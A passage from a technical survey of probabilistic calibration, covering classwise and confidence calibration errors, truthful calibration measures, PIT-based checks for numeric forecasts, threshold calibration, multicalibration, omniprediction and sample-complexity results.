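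Binning each outcome separately gave the lowest classwise error on both data sets, but the resulting probabilities need not sum to one. For example, three outcomes might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Dividing each by their total, 1.2, gives a valid probability distribution but changes every probability that binning had corrected. In the table, this rescaling raises the classwise error above that of the unrepaired network. Anyone who needs to add up probabilities or compare expected losses has to accept the higher classwise error or use another method.

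When there are many classes, the data for checking any single outcome also become imbalanced. With 1,000 equally common classes and 25,000 held-out images, each outcome has 25 positive cases and 24,975 negative ones. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) therefore uses a top-versus-all approach, which fits the correction to whether the top answer was right. Scaling methods can use the same target. A temperature fitted to it would not change the 60 per cent chance of dry weather, which is already correct.

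Top-versus-all repairs only confidence calibration. It would not change the probabilities from the program that gives two kinds of patient different diagnoses, both with 60 per cent confidence, because 60 per cent of all the diagnoses are right.

The more recent recalibrator in *V-ECE* combines the two styles of repair. It starts from temperature scaling and adds a correction built from many small decision trees, which can fit patterns that a single temperature cannot.

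### Low error from trivial repairs

The trivial repair that gives every case the model's average accuracy as its confidence amounts to histogram binning with a single bin. Chidambaram and Ge compared it with serious repairs of their thousand-class image classifier, all fitted on 10,000 images and tested on 40,000:

| Repair | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
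| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | 0.272 | infinite |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | 0.241 | infinite |
| Average accuracy for every case | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

Isotonic regression replaces the bins with a rising step curve fitted to the data. Like histogram binning, it can assign a class zero probability, which makes the log loss infinite if that class occurs.

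A better estimator of the calibration error would not have exposed the trivial repair, because the repaired confidence is in fact calibrated. Chidambaram and Ge also measured the error with bins that adapt to the data and with a smoothed estimator that uses no bins, and the trivial repair scored 0.002 on both. Accuracy would not have exposed it either, since the repair leaves accuracy unchanged. Yet they name several influential papers, including a 2019 study of a widely used training method, that reported little besides accuracy and some form of ECE.

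Both proper scores in the table detect the trick. A simpler warning sign is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A constant confidence gives an area of 0.5, no better than chance. But the area does not depend on the other entries of the vector.

Chidambaram and Ge also propose a diagram that shows both parts of the score. It plots the usual curve of accuracy against confidence and surrounds it with a band. The band's width is the part of the score that the confidence error does not explain. For the trivial repair, the curve shrinks to one point on the diagonal with a very wide band.

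### Measures that reward the truth

A constant forecast can also have a lower measured ECE than the forecasts of someone who knows every true probability. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster who knows these probabilities states a different one for almost every case. Without bins, each forecast is compared with a single outcome, which is 0 or 1, so the measured ECE is at least 1/3. Always forecasting 0.5 pools all the cases, so the measured ECE shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

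Grouping forecasts into bins reduces the constant forecast's advantage over honest forecasts but does not remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* estimates the honest forecaster's sampling error at roughly √(m/n) for m bins and n cases, against √(1/n) for the constant forecast. With 15 bins, the honest forecaster's error is almost four times as large. Hartline and colleagues prove that under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all forecasts with their average does not increase the measured error on any sample. A doctor judged by such a measure therefore has a reason not to report an honest assessment.

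They call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. A small change to the binned error is enough. Within each bin, add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and square the sum, then add the squares over all bins and divide by n²:

(1/n²) Σ_B ( Σ_{i in B} (s_i − y_i) )².

The usual squared error divides each bin's contribution by the size of the bin, which penalises a forecaster whose cases fall into many small bins. Without that division, chance contributes (1/n²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i) on average, where p_i is the true probability. This amount does not depend on the forecasts or the bins. The rest of the expected error comes from bias and is zero for an honest forecaster.

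Hartline and colleagues' measure splits the forecasts into two bins and averages the error over all positions of the boundary from 0 to 1, so nobody has to choose the number of bins. Sorting the forecasts is the slowest step in computing it exactly, but an approximation good enough for a calibration test takes time proportional to the number of cases.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* extends the idea to classwise and full-distribution calibration. For a fully calibrated forecaster, the expected full-distribution error is the Brier score divided by the number of forecasts. Over 1,000 days, the four calibrated weather forecasters would have expected errors of 0.00054, 0.00052, 0.000435 and 0.00041, so the most informative one has the lowest error. All four errors approach zero as the number of days grows, as they should for calibrated forecasters.

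Confidence calibration error needs a correction because forecasters choose which answer to put on top. Suppose three of ten outcomes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the rest never occur. An honest forecaster names the first with confidence 0.5, and over n forecasts chance contributes 0.5 × 0.5 / n = 0.25/n to the error. A second forecaster gives all ten outcomes a probability of 0.1, and the tie-breaking rule happens to pick the third. Its error is only 0.1 × 0.9 / n = 0.09/n, although its top answer is usually wrong. Adding the share of wrong top answers, divided by n, changes the errors to 0.75/n and 0.99/n, so the honest forecaster now has the lower error.

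Truthful errors also make rankings of models easier to reproduce. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* followed 40 training runs of a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, applied temperature scaling at each stage, and compared the calibration errors with the share of wrong answers. These are the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

| Calibration error | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
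|---|---|---|---|
| Usual confidence ECE | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Corrected confidence error | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Truthful classwise error | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With the usual ECE, changing the number of bins alone can make the better models look either better or worse calibrated. The classwise error ranks the models in nearly the same order whatever the number of bins, while the corrected confidence error is still sensitive to it. Some of the agreement with accuracy is built in, because a truthful error behaves like a proper score when the forecasts are nearly calibrated. The guarantee about rankings also holds only for nearly calibrated forecasts. If a model is far from calibrated, its bias can outweigh the advantage of being better informed.

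## Calibration when the outcome is a number

A forecast of a temperature, a cost or a completion date spreads its probability over a range of values, so forecasters state it as a curve. The curve F gives, for every value t, the probability F(t) that the outcome will be at most t. If F(20) = 0.3 and F(25) = 0.9 for tomorrow's temperature in degrees, the chance that it will be above 20 but at most 25 is 60 per cent. The curve also gives quantiles. The 0.9-quantile is the value t at which F(t) = 0.9, which here is 25 degrees.

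A probability forecast for a continuous quantity, such as temperature, has no natural top answer. Any exact value has probability zero, and the value with the highest probability density can depend on the unit. For example, the densest value for a car's fuel use in litres per kilometre may not correspond to the densest value in kilometres per litre. Calibration checks therefore use quantiles, cut-offs or the whole distribution.

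### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the height of the forecast curve at the value that occurred, F(Y). If tomorrow's temperature turns out to be 25 degrees, the PIT is 0.9. A forecaster is probabilistically calibrated if the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1:

P(F(Y) ≤ α) = α, for every α between 0 and 1.

For continuous curves, this means the outcome falls at or below the stated α-quantile a fraction α of the time. An interval from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile then contains the outcome 90 per cent of the time. Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, call this property quantile calibration, a name that other authors use for a stronger property. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, call it average calibration.

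A histogram of PIT values can also show what is wrong with the forecasts. According to Gneiting and colleagues, a hump in the middle indicates curves that are too spread out, a U shape often means they are too narrow, and a slope indicates bias. Checking a single interval is less informative. In their study of 5,136 wind-speed forecasts for a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest, one method's 90 per cent intervals contained 90.4 per cent of the outcomes, but its 50 per cent intervals contained 55.6 per cent.

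Marginal calibration compares the average forecast with the overall record, as it does for classes, but at every cut-off t:

E[F(t)] = P(Y ≤ t).

Auto-calibration is full-distribution calibration applied to curves. Among all cases with the same curve F, the outcomes must follow that curve:

P(Y ≤ t | F) = F(t), for every t.

Song and colleagues call this distribution calibration. It implies the other two, by the same averaging argument as for classes.

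### Four forecasters

Gneiting and colleagues compare forecasters in an invented climate. Each day has a state μ drawn from N(0, 1), where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The day's outcome, which could be the temperature in degrees above the seasonal norm, is then drawn from N(μ, 1). Across all days, the outcome follows N(0, 2).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Probabilistic | Marginal | Auto-calibrated |
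|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Unfocused | equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), with τ = 1 or −1 at random | yes | no | no |
| Sign-reversed | N(−μ, 1) | no | yes | no |

The climatological forecaster is the base-rate forecaster again, issuing the same curve every day. The sign-reversed forecaster treats warm days as cold and cold days as warm. Because the two are equally common, the average forecast is still exactly right. But when μ is 2, the stated 90 per cent interval runs from about −3.6 to −0.4, and the outcome is almost always above it.

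The unfocused forecaster's errors are harder to detect. Suppose the curve mixes N(1.5, 1) and N(2.5, 1), so that its median is 2. The true state may be either 1.5 or 2.5, but it is 1.5 on 88 per cent of such days because states near the norm are more common. The outcome therefore exceeds the stated median only 35 per cent of the time. When the stated median is −2, the outcome exceeds it 65 per cent of the time. These two errors cancel in the PIT histogram, which is perfectly flat, but not in the average forecast, whose variance is 2.5 instead of 2.

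The next table shows how the 90 per cent intervals performed and gives the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for curves that adds up the squared error of the stated probability over all cut-offs. The first three rows come from Gneiting and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 days, and the last row follows from the formulas.

| Forecaster | Coverage | Interval width | Score |
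|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Sign-reversed | 54% | 3.29 | 1.39 |

The unfocused forecaster scores better than the climatological one, even though only the latter is auto-calibrated.

A forecaster whose PIT distribution is not uniform may still appear to pass the PIT test. In an example that Gneiting and colleagues take from Hamill, the forecaster picks at random each day among N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) and N(μ, 1.69). All three are wrong, yet the PIT distribution is never more than 0.0032 from uniform. With 10,000 days, the sampling error near the middle of the distribution is about 0.005, so a histogram would look flat.

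Gneiting and colleagues also defined a third property, exceedance calibration, by comparing the forecasts with the true distributions. The sign-reversed forecaster has this property, but the climatological forecaster does not. Gneiting and colleagues knew of no way to check it from data, and the hierarchy Gneiting later developed with Resin does not include it.

### Correct coverage, misleading intervals

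A forecaster's 90 per cent intervals can have exactly 90 per cent coverage overall and still be wrong for every case. This example uses a construction by Gneiting and colleagues. Half of a builder's jobs are risky, with a delay in weeks that follows N(0, 16), and half are routine, with a delay that follows N(0, 1). A negative delay means the job finishes early. For risky jobs, the forecaster states an equal mixture of N(0, 16) and N(0, 4), and for routine jobs, an equal mixture of N(0, 4) and N(0, 1).

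| Jobs | Correct 90% interval | Stated 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | ±6.6 weeks | ±5.2 weeks | 81% |
| Routine | ±1.6 weeks | ±2.6 weeks | 99% |

The average coverage is 90 per cent, and the errors cancel in the same way at every other level, so the forecaster is probabilistically calibrated. For a client with a risky job, however, the outcome is almost twice as likely as stated to fall outside the interval. The stated intervals are also narrower on average than the correct ones. If calibration meant only a flat PIT histogram, following Gneiting and colleagues' advice to maximise sharpness subject to calibration would therefore mean choosing this forecaster over the ideal one.

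The usual recalibration would not help here. It learns one map from stated to observed probabilities and applies it to every curve, and that map would change nothing because the overall frequencies are already right. Song and colleagues instead make the correction depend on the forecast's mean and variance. A particular mean and variance usually occur together only once in the held-out data, so their method also uses outcomes from cases with similar forecasts. It could widen the curves for risky jobs and narrow them for routine ones.

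### Quantiles and cut-offs

Two intermediate requirements group the forecasts by one feature of the curve. Quantile calibration, in the stronger sense, groups them by a stated quantile. Among all forecasts whose 0.9-quantile is 25 degrees, the temperature must be at most 25 on 90 per cent of days. Threshold calibration groups them by the probability at a cut-off:

P(Y ≤ t | F(t) = p) = p, for every cut-off t and every stated probability p.

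In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2021) show that quantile calibration and threshold calibration are equivalent when the forecasts are continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution curves over the same range of outcomes. A curve has its 0.9-quantile at 25 exactly when it gives "at most 25" a probability of 0.9, so both checks group the same cases. Under these conditions, either kind of calibration also implies probabilistic and marginal calibration. Their proof covers forecasters who choose from a countable set of curves, and they conjecture that the result holds without this restriction.

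Neither requirement implies auto-calibration, as the six forecasts over three outcomes in the section on the whole distribution show. If the outcomes are delivery in one, two or three days, every cut-off question is about either "one day" or "at most two days". The forecaster's probabilities for both are calibrated, yet all six curves are wrong.

A forecast whose curve has jumps, such as one for a whole number of days, can be quantile and threshold calibrated but not probabilistically calibrated. Gneiting and Resin give an example over three values, where this holds even when the PIT is randomised across each jump in the usual way. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, use a slightly looser definition of probabilistic calibration, which quantile calibration does imply.

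### Decisions that turn on a cut-off

Sahoo and colleagues consider a hospital that books a new patient if a current one is likely to leave soon enough. To show what can go wrong, we can treat the outcomes in another of Gneiting and Resin's examples as lengths of stay. The forecaster issues three different forecasts equally often. Each gives the probabilities that the patient leaves during the first, second and third days, with all times within a day equally likely.

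| Stated | True frequencies | Gone within 1.5 days, stated | Gone within 1.5 days, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.625 | 0.55 |
| (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.45 |

This forecaster is both probabilistically and marginally calibrated. Suppose the hospital needs the bed in a day and a half, and its loss is 6 for a booking without a free bed and 4 for a free bed without a booking. It should book whenever the forecast chance of a free bed is above 0.6, which happens only after the first forecast. The hospital expects an average loss of (0.375 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.375 × 4)/3, or about 1.92, but the actual average is (0.45 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.45 × 4)/3, or about 2.17.

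Sahoo and colleagues call the difference between the expected and actual average loss the reliability gap. Threshold calibration removes this gap for any cut-off and any losses assigned to the mistakes. The hospital makes the same decision for all patients with the same stated chance p of leaving in time, and a fraction p of them do leave in time, so it correctly predicts how often it will make each kind of mistake.

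Their own definition of threshold calibration is stricter. For every cut-off, they split the cases into those whose stated probability is at most some level α and those above it, and they require a uniform PIT in both groups:

P(F(Y) ≤ c | F(t) ≤ α) = c, for all t, α and c.

Gneiting and Resin call this strong threshold calibration and place it between auto-calibration and the ordinary version. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as exactly the condition needed for a zero reliability gap. This overstates the requirement when the decision and its costs depend on the same cut-off, as in the hospital, because the ordinary version is then enough. Gneiting and Resin give an example, with two partly identical curves, that satisfies the ordinary version but not the strong one.

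Sahoo and colleagues' algorithm aims for the strong version by finding the cut-off and level with the largest error, splitting the cases there, recalibrating each part separately and repeating. It reaches an error of at most ε within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². They tested it on hospital stays and several standard data sets, where it reduced the reliability gap more than the alternatives did and kept the actual losses similar or lower. Recalibrating only the overall PIT did not consistently reduce the gap.

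Aiming for auto-calibration worked with simple normal curves, but with more flexible ones it increased both the gap and the losses. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that too few held-out cases had similar curves. The same shortage of repeated forecasts makes full calibration hard with many classes.

Sahoo and colleagues point out that an accurate prediction of the loss does not make the loss small, since even a base-rate forecaster is threshold calibrated. The guarantee also assumes that decisions do not affect the outcomes, so it could fail if the hospital discharged patients early to make room for the ones it had booked.

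### Means, variances and other summaries

Many users want a single number from the curve, such as its mean. Gneiting and Resin define calibration for any such summary by grouping forecasts by its stated value. For example, the temperature must average 20 degrees across all forecasts with a mean of 20. The unfocused forecaster has no overall bias, but it fails this check because the average outcome is 1.62 on days when its stated mean is 2.

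They also apply the earlier decomposition of proper scores to summaries, with "miscalibration" for reliability and "discrimination" for resolution. For the mean, the score is the squared error. In the invented climate the uncertainty is 2, and the four forecasters' means give these values:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
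| Climatological | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfocused | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Sign-reversed | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The sign-reversed forecaster discriminates between days as well as the ideal forecaster does, and anyone who noticed the mistake could correct the forecasts by changing the sign.

Auto-calibration does not guarantee that every summary is calibrated. The ideal forecaster states a variance of 1 every day, but the outcomes across all days have a variance of 2 because they include both warm and cold days. Gneiting and Resin prove that auto-calibration does guarantee calibrated means, quantiles and cut-off probabilities. For each of these, the correct value is the one at which some simple error averages zero, such as the forecast minus the outcome for the mean. If the error averages zero for every curve, it still does after pooling curves with the same stated value. The variance has no such error because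 it also depends on the mean. If forecasts are grouped by both mean and variance, the outcomes in each group have the stated variance.

### Guarantees for new cases

As with classes, a forecaster can make forecasts auto-calibrated on past cases by sorting those cases into bins and stating the distribution of outcomes in each bin. Allen and colleagues prove that every method that is always auto-calibrated on its own training data works this way. For a new case, they add it to its bin, try every possible outcome and keep the lowest and highest cumulative probability curves. If 40 of the 99 earlier patients in a bin stayed at most three days, adding the new patient makes the count 40 or 41 out of 100, so the band between the two curves runs from 0.40 to 0.41 at three days.

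The band is certain to contain an auto-calibrated forecast if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The exponential bound on testing full calibration doesn't prevent this, because there are only as many curves as bins. More bins allow sharper forecasts but widen the band, because each bin holds fewer earlier patients. With only nine in a bin, the band would be 0.1 wide.

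Standard methods of this kind, known as conformal predictive systems, guarantee only probabilistic calibration. Allen and colleagues note that forecasts with this property can still be unreliable for extreme events. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) addresses such events with a PIT restricted to outcomes between two values a and b:

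(F(Y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

Suppose a forecast gives F(30) = 0.90, F(32) = 0.95 and F(40) = 1, and the temperature reaches 32 degrees. The restricted PIT is (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.5. Over all days when the temperature falls between 30 and 40 degrees, an auto-calibrated forecaster's restricted PIT values are uniformly distributed. But the restricted PIT depends only on the shape of F between 30 and 40 degrees, so a forecaster who always states half the true chance of a temperature in that range could still produce uniform values.

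## Calibration within groups of inputs

Every check so far sorts cases only by the forecast they received. The checks differ in whether they cover the top answer, each outcome in turn, or the whole vector. A separate question is which groups of inputs the forecasts must be calibrated on.

Suppose two hospitals with the same number of patients use the same diagnostic program, which gives every patient a probability of 0.5 for flu, 0.3 for a cold and 0.2 for pneumonia.

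| Hospital | Stated | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| B | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Both together | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |

The program is fully calibrated overall, yet it overstates the risk of pneumonia in hospital A and understates it in hospital B. Now suppose the same forecasts meet different patients:

| Hospital | Stated | True frequencies |
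|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |
| B | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |

This time, in each hospital, the top answer, flu, is right half the time, as stated, but pneumonia is more common than stated. Checking only the top answer misses this error, even when the patients are split by hospital. The error in the first table is missed if the check pools the hospitals, even if it covers every outcome.

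Recalibrating separately in each hospital would fix both programs, because no patient belongs to two hospitals. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) points out that this approach fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list. Groups defined by age, clinic and combinations of symptoms overlap and are too numerous to list.

### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

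Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration for this situation. They treat yes-or-no outcomes. If f(X) is the stated probability for an input X, and the collection of groups includes the whole population, multicalibration requires

A predictor f is calibrated within groups if P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, X in S) = v for every group S in the collection and every probability v that f assigns to inputs in S.

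Multiaccuracy is weaker, because it requires only that the average forecast in each group match the average outcome:

E[Y − f(X) | X in S] = 0, for every group S in the collection.

If everyone in a group has a 50 per cent chance of an illness, a program that predicts 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half is multiaccurate on that group but far from calibrated. In the bets described in the section on the whole distribution, the bettor's stake can depend only on the patient's group under multiaccuracy, but can also depend on the forecast under multicalibration.

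Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with discrimination. A lender could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts are calibrated on the community, but they hurt its creditworthy members. If the lender's data can identify those members, adding them to the collection as a group forces the forecasts for them to be right on average.

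The collection cannot include every possible group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, note that the cases a program gets wrong also form a group, and that calibration on that group might require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a simple computation can pick out from the data in advance, such as all those defined by combinations of four attributes.

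### The correction algorithm

Their algorithm looks for violations and removes them one at a time:

1. Give everyone a probability of 1/2.
2. Find a group and a narrow range of forecasts for which the average outcome differs from the average forecast by more than a tolerance α. Skip combinations with very few members.
3. Add the difference to the forecast of each member of that combination, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
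4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no violation remains. Then give everyone in the same forecast range the average forecast of that range.

For example, suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are old and half are young. In hospital A, the true risk of a complication is 0.9 for old patients and 0.5 for young patients. In hospital B, it is 0.5 for old patients and 0.1 for young patients. The collection contains three groups: all patients, patients in hospital A, and old patients. The last column shows the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true risks.

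| Correction | A, old | A, young | B, old | B, young | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Hospital A at 0.5: raise to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Everyone at 0.5: lower to 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Old at 0.7: raise to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Old at 0.3: raise to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Hospital A at 0.7: lower to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
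| Everyone at 0.3: lower to 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first correction spoils the forecast for young patients in hospital A, which was already right, and the second does the same for old patients in hospital B. Such setbacks might seem to allow the algorithm to go round in circles. It cannot, because every correction lowers the squared error. Let x_i be the forecast for person i, p_i the true risk, and δ the amount by which the average risk exceeds the average forecast among the n people whose forecasts change. The sum of their squared errors falls by

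In a group of n inputs, let p_i be the probability assigned to a given outcome on input i, and let x_i be 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. If p_i − x_i averages δ over the group, subtracting δ from every p_i reduces the total squared error by nδ²: Σ (p_i − x_i)² − Σ (p_i − x_i − δ)² = 2δ Σ (p_i − x_i) − nδ² = 2nδ² − nδ² = nδ².

The first correction moves the forecasts for half the patients by 0.2, which reduces the average squared error by ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. Limiting forecasts to the range from 0 to 1 can only bring them closer to the true risks.

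The number of corrections is limited because each one lowers the average squared error, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the smallest group makes up a share γ of the population and each range of forecasts has width λ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues skip any combination of group and range that contains less than a share αλ of the group, and they allow for some error in the estimated frequencies. Each correction then lowers the average squared error by at least α³λγ/16, so there can be at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections. When α, λ and γ are all 0.1, this worst-case limit is 1.6 million, far more than the six corrections in the example.

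To forecast for a new patient, the program has to repeat these corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes an implementation that saves them as a list and applies them in order.

The algorithm can also start from an existing model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the resulting forecaster's average squared distance from the true risks is less than the original model's plus 6α. This guarantee is loose, since it allows an increase of up to 0.06 at α = 0.01. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) describes the trade as a lower loss in return for a more complex forecaster.

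With real data, the algorithm has to estimate each group's frequencies from a sample. Its earlier corrections affect which combinations it examines next, so reusing the same sample can lead it to correct for chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this overfitting by adding noise to the frequency estimates, a technique from privacy research. Multiaccuracy avoids the problem because its groups are fixed in advance.

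### Real and simulated outcomes

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) evaluates forecasts by whether a tester can distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. The tester is given a randomly drawn patient's record and an outcome, which is either the real one or one simulated using the forecast probability for that patient. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable, up to ε, if for every tester in a chosen collection, the probabilities of accepting a real and a simulated outcome differ by at most ε.

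In the first two-hospital table, a tester could accept "flu" in hospital A and "no flu" in hospital B. This tester accepts 60 per cent of the real outcomes and 50 per cent of the simulated ones. A tester who sees only the forecast and the outcome cannot tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

If a(x, y) is the probability that the tester accepts outcome y for patient x, the difference between the two acceptance rates is

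E[ (a(X, 1) − a(X, 0)) (Y − f(X)) ].

This is the average profit from a bet whose stake depends on the patient. Testers who see only the record therefore check multiaccuracy, and testers who also see the forecast check multicalibration. *Outcome Indistinguishability* defines four levels of tester access to the forecaster, and more access gives a stronger guarantee.

### One forecaster for many losses

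People who use the same forecasts may have different losses. Suppose untreated flu causes a loss of 1, and treatment prevents that loss but carries its own loss of 0.55 at one clinic and 0.45 at another. Both clinics serve patients from the two hospitals in the first table and receive a forecast of 0.5 for everyone. The first clinic treats nobody and loses 0.5 per patient, while the second treats everybody and loses 0.45. If they treated only the patients from hospital A, the first would lose (0.55 + 0.4)/2 = 0.475 per patient and the second (0.45 + 0.4)/2 = 0.425. Forecasts calibrated in each hospital, 0.6 and 0.4, would lead both clinics to do this.

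An omnipredictor makes forecasts that work for a whole family of losses. If a user with any loss in the family takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast, the user's average loss is at most ε above that of the best rule in a chosen benchmark class. The forecaster's developer does not need to know which loss the user has. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, credit a 2022 paper with the idea and with the proof that multicalibration on suitable groups is enough to achieve it.

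Simulated outcomes help to explain why. For any loss in the family and any rule in the benchmark class,

real loss from following the forecasts ≈ simulated loss from following them ≤ simulated loss from the rule ≈ real loss from the rule.

The first step requires only overall calibration, since the user's action depends only on the forecast. The middle step holds because the user chose the best action for the simulated outcomes. The last step requires multiaccuracy, with stakes equal to how much the outcome changes the rule's loss, ℓ(h(x), 1) − ℓ(h(x), 0) for a loss ℓ and a rule h. Overall calibration and multiaccuracy are therefore enough, and full multicalibration is not necessary.

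The guarantee depends on the benchmark class. If no rule in the class may use the hospital as an input, a forecast of 0.5 for everyone already meets the guarantee, and both clinics continue to incur avoidable losses.

### Many outcomes

With three or more outcomes, one can require any of the earlier notions of calibration to hold within groups. For the classwise version, the correction algorithm can treat each outcome separately, but the corrected probabilities may no longer sum to one, as with histogram binning.

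The full version requires the observed frequencies to match the whole vector in every group that receives it:

P(Y = k | f(X) = p, X in S) = p_k, for every outcome k, vector p and group S.

Calibrating the full distribution within every group includes calibrating it over the whole population, which is one of the groups, so it also requires resources exponential in the number of outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues observe that the algorithms for indistinguishability and for minimising many losses scale exponentially too, because they aim for full calibration or something similarly demanding. The 2025 survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* still lists efficient and meaningful calibration for many outcomes as an open question.

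### How many cases it takes

Several papers from 2026 show how the number of cases needed grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Requirement | Cases needed | Halving ε multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall, or in a fixed number of groups | 1/ε² | 4 |
| Omniprediction | 1/ε² | 4 |
| Overall calibration and multiaccuracy, random forecasts allowed | 1/ε^(5/2) | 5.7 |
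| The same, without random forecasts | 1/ε^(8/3) | 6.3 |
| Multicalibration of means, including probabilities | 1/ε³ | 8 |
| Multicalibration of a mean and its mean absolute deviation | 1/ε⁴ | 16 |
| Multicalibration of mean, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 32 |

All these results assume independent cases from one unchanging distribution. The number of groups may grow as a fixed power of 1/ε, except in the first row. For omniprediction, the number of cases needed also depends on how complex the losses and benchmark rules are.

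*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves the inverse-cube requirement by constructing about 1/ε kinds of input and a small collection of groups for which a multicalibrated forecaster must estimate the mean for nearly every kind. Estimating one mean to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases, so estimating them all takes about 1/ε³. The original algorithm's guarantee required about 1/ε⁷ by the same measure. If the number of groups is fixed, about 1/ε² cases are enough, because the groups divide the population into a fixed number of parts and one can estimate the mean in each.

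The error in these results is the expected calibration error within a group multiplied by the group's share of the population. So a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has an error of at most 0.01, however wrong the forecasts for it are. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error relative to the group's own size, which protects small groups better but requires more cases as the smallest group shrinks.

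The first algorithms to need only about 1/ε³ cases made random forecasts, so two patients with identical records could receive different scores. Such a forecaster may be calibrated only because it is random. In an example from Noarov and Roth, one kind of patient never has the outcome and another, equally common kind always does. The forecaster gives the first kind 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it always gave each kind just one of these numbers, its error would be at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth still constructed an algorithm that needs only about 1/ε³ cases and whose forecasts are not random. It restricts the forecasts for frequently seen inputs to a narrow range around their observed averages before fixing the random choices.

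Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that forecasters without randomness need more cases than those with it to achieve both overall calibration and multiaccuracy. Their algorithm for random forecasts is efficient, but the one without randomness can take exponential time.

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts of several related quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of the length of a hospital stay. A forecast of the variance alone can be impossible to multicalibrate, because pooling groups with different means raises the variance, as it did for the ideal forecaster of temperatures. Forecasting the mean as well keeps these groups separate. The number of cases needed to forecast k such quantities grows as 1/ε^(k+2), under regularity conditions on how the quantities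 depend on one another.

They also report an exponent of d + 2 for forecasting d means at once, when calibration conditions on all d together. A vector over L outcomes has L − 1 free probabilities, which suggests an exponent of L + 1. For ten outcomes, halving the error would then take about 2,000 times as many cases.

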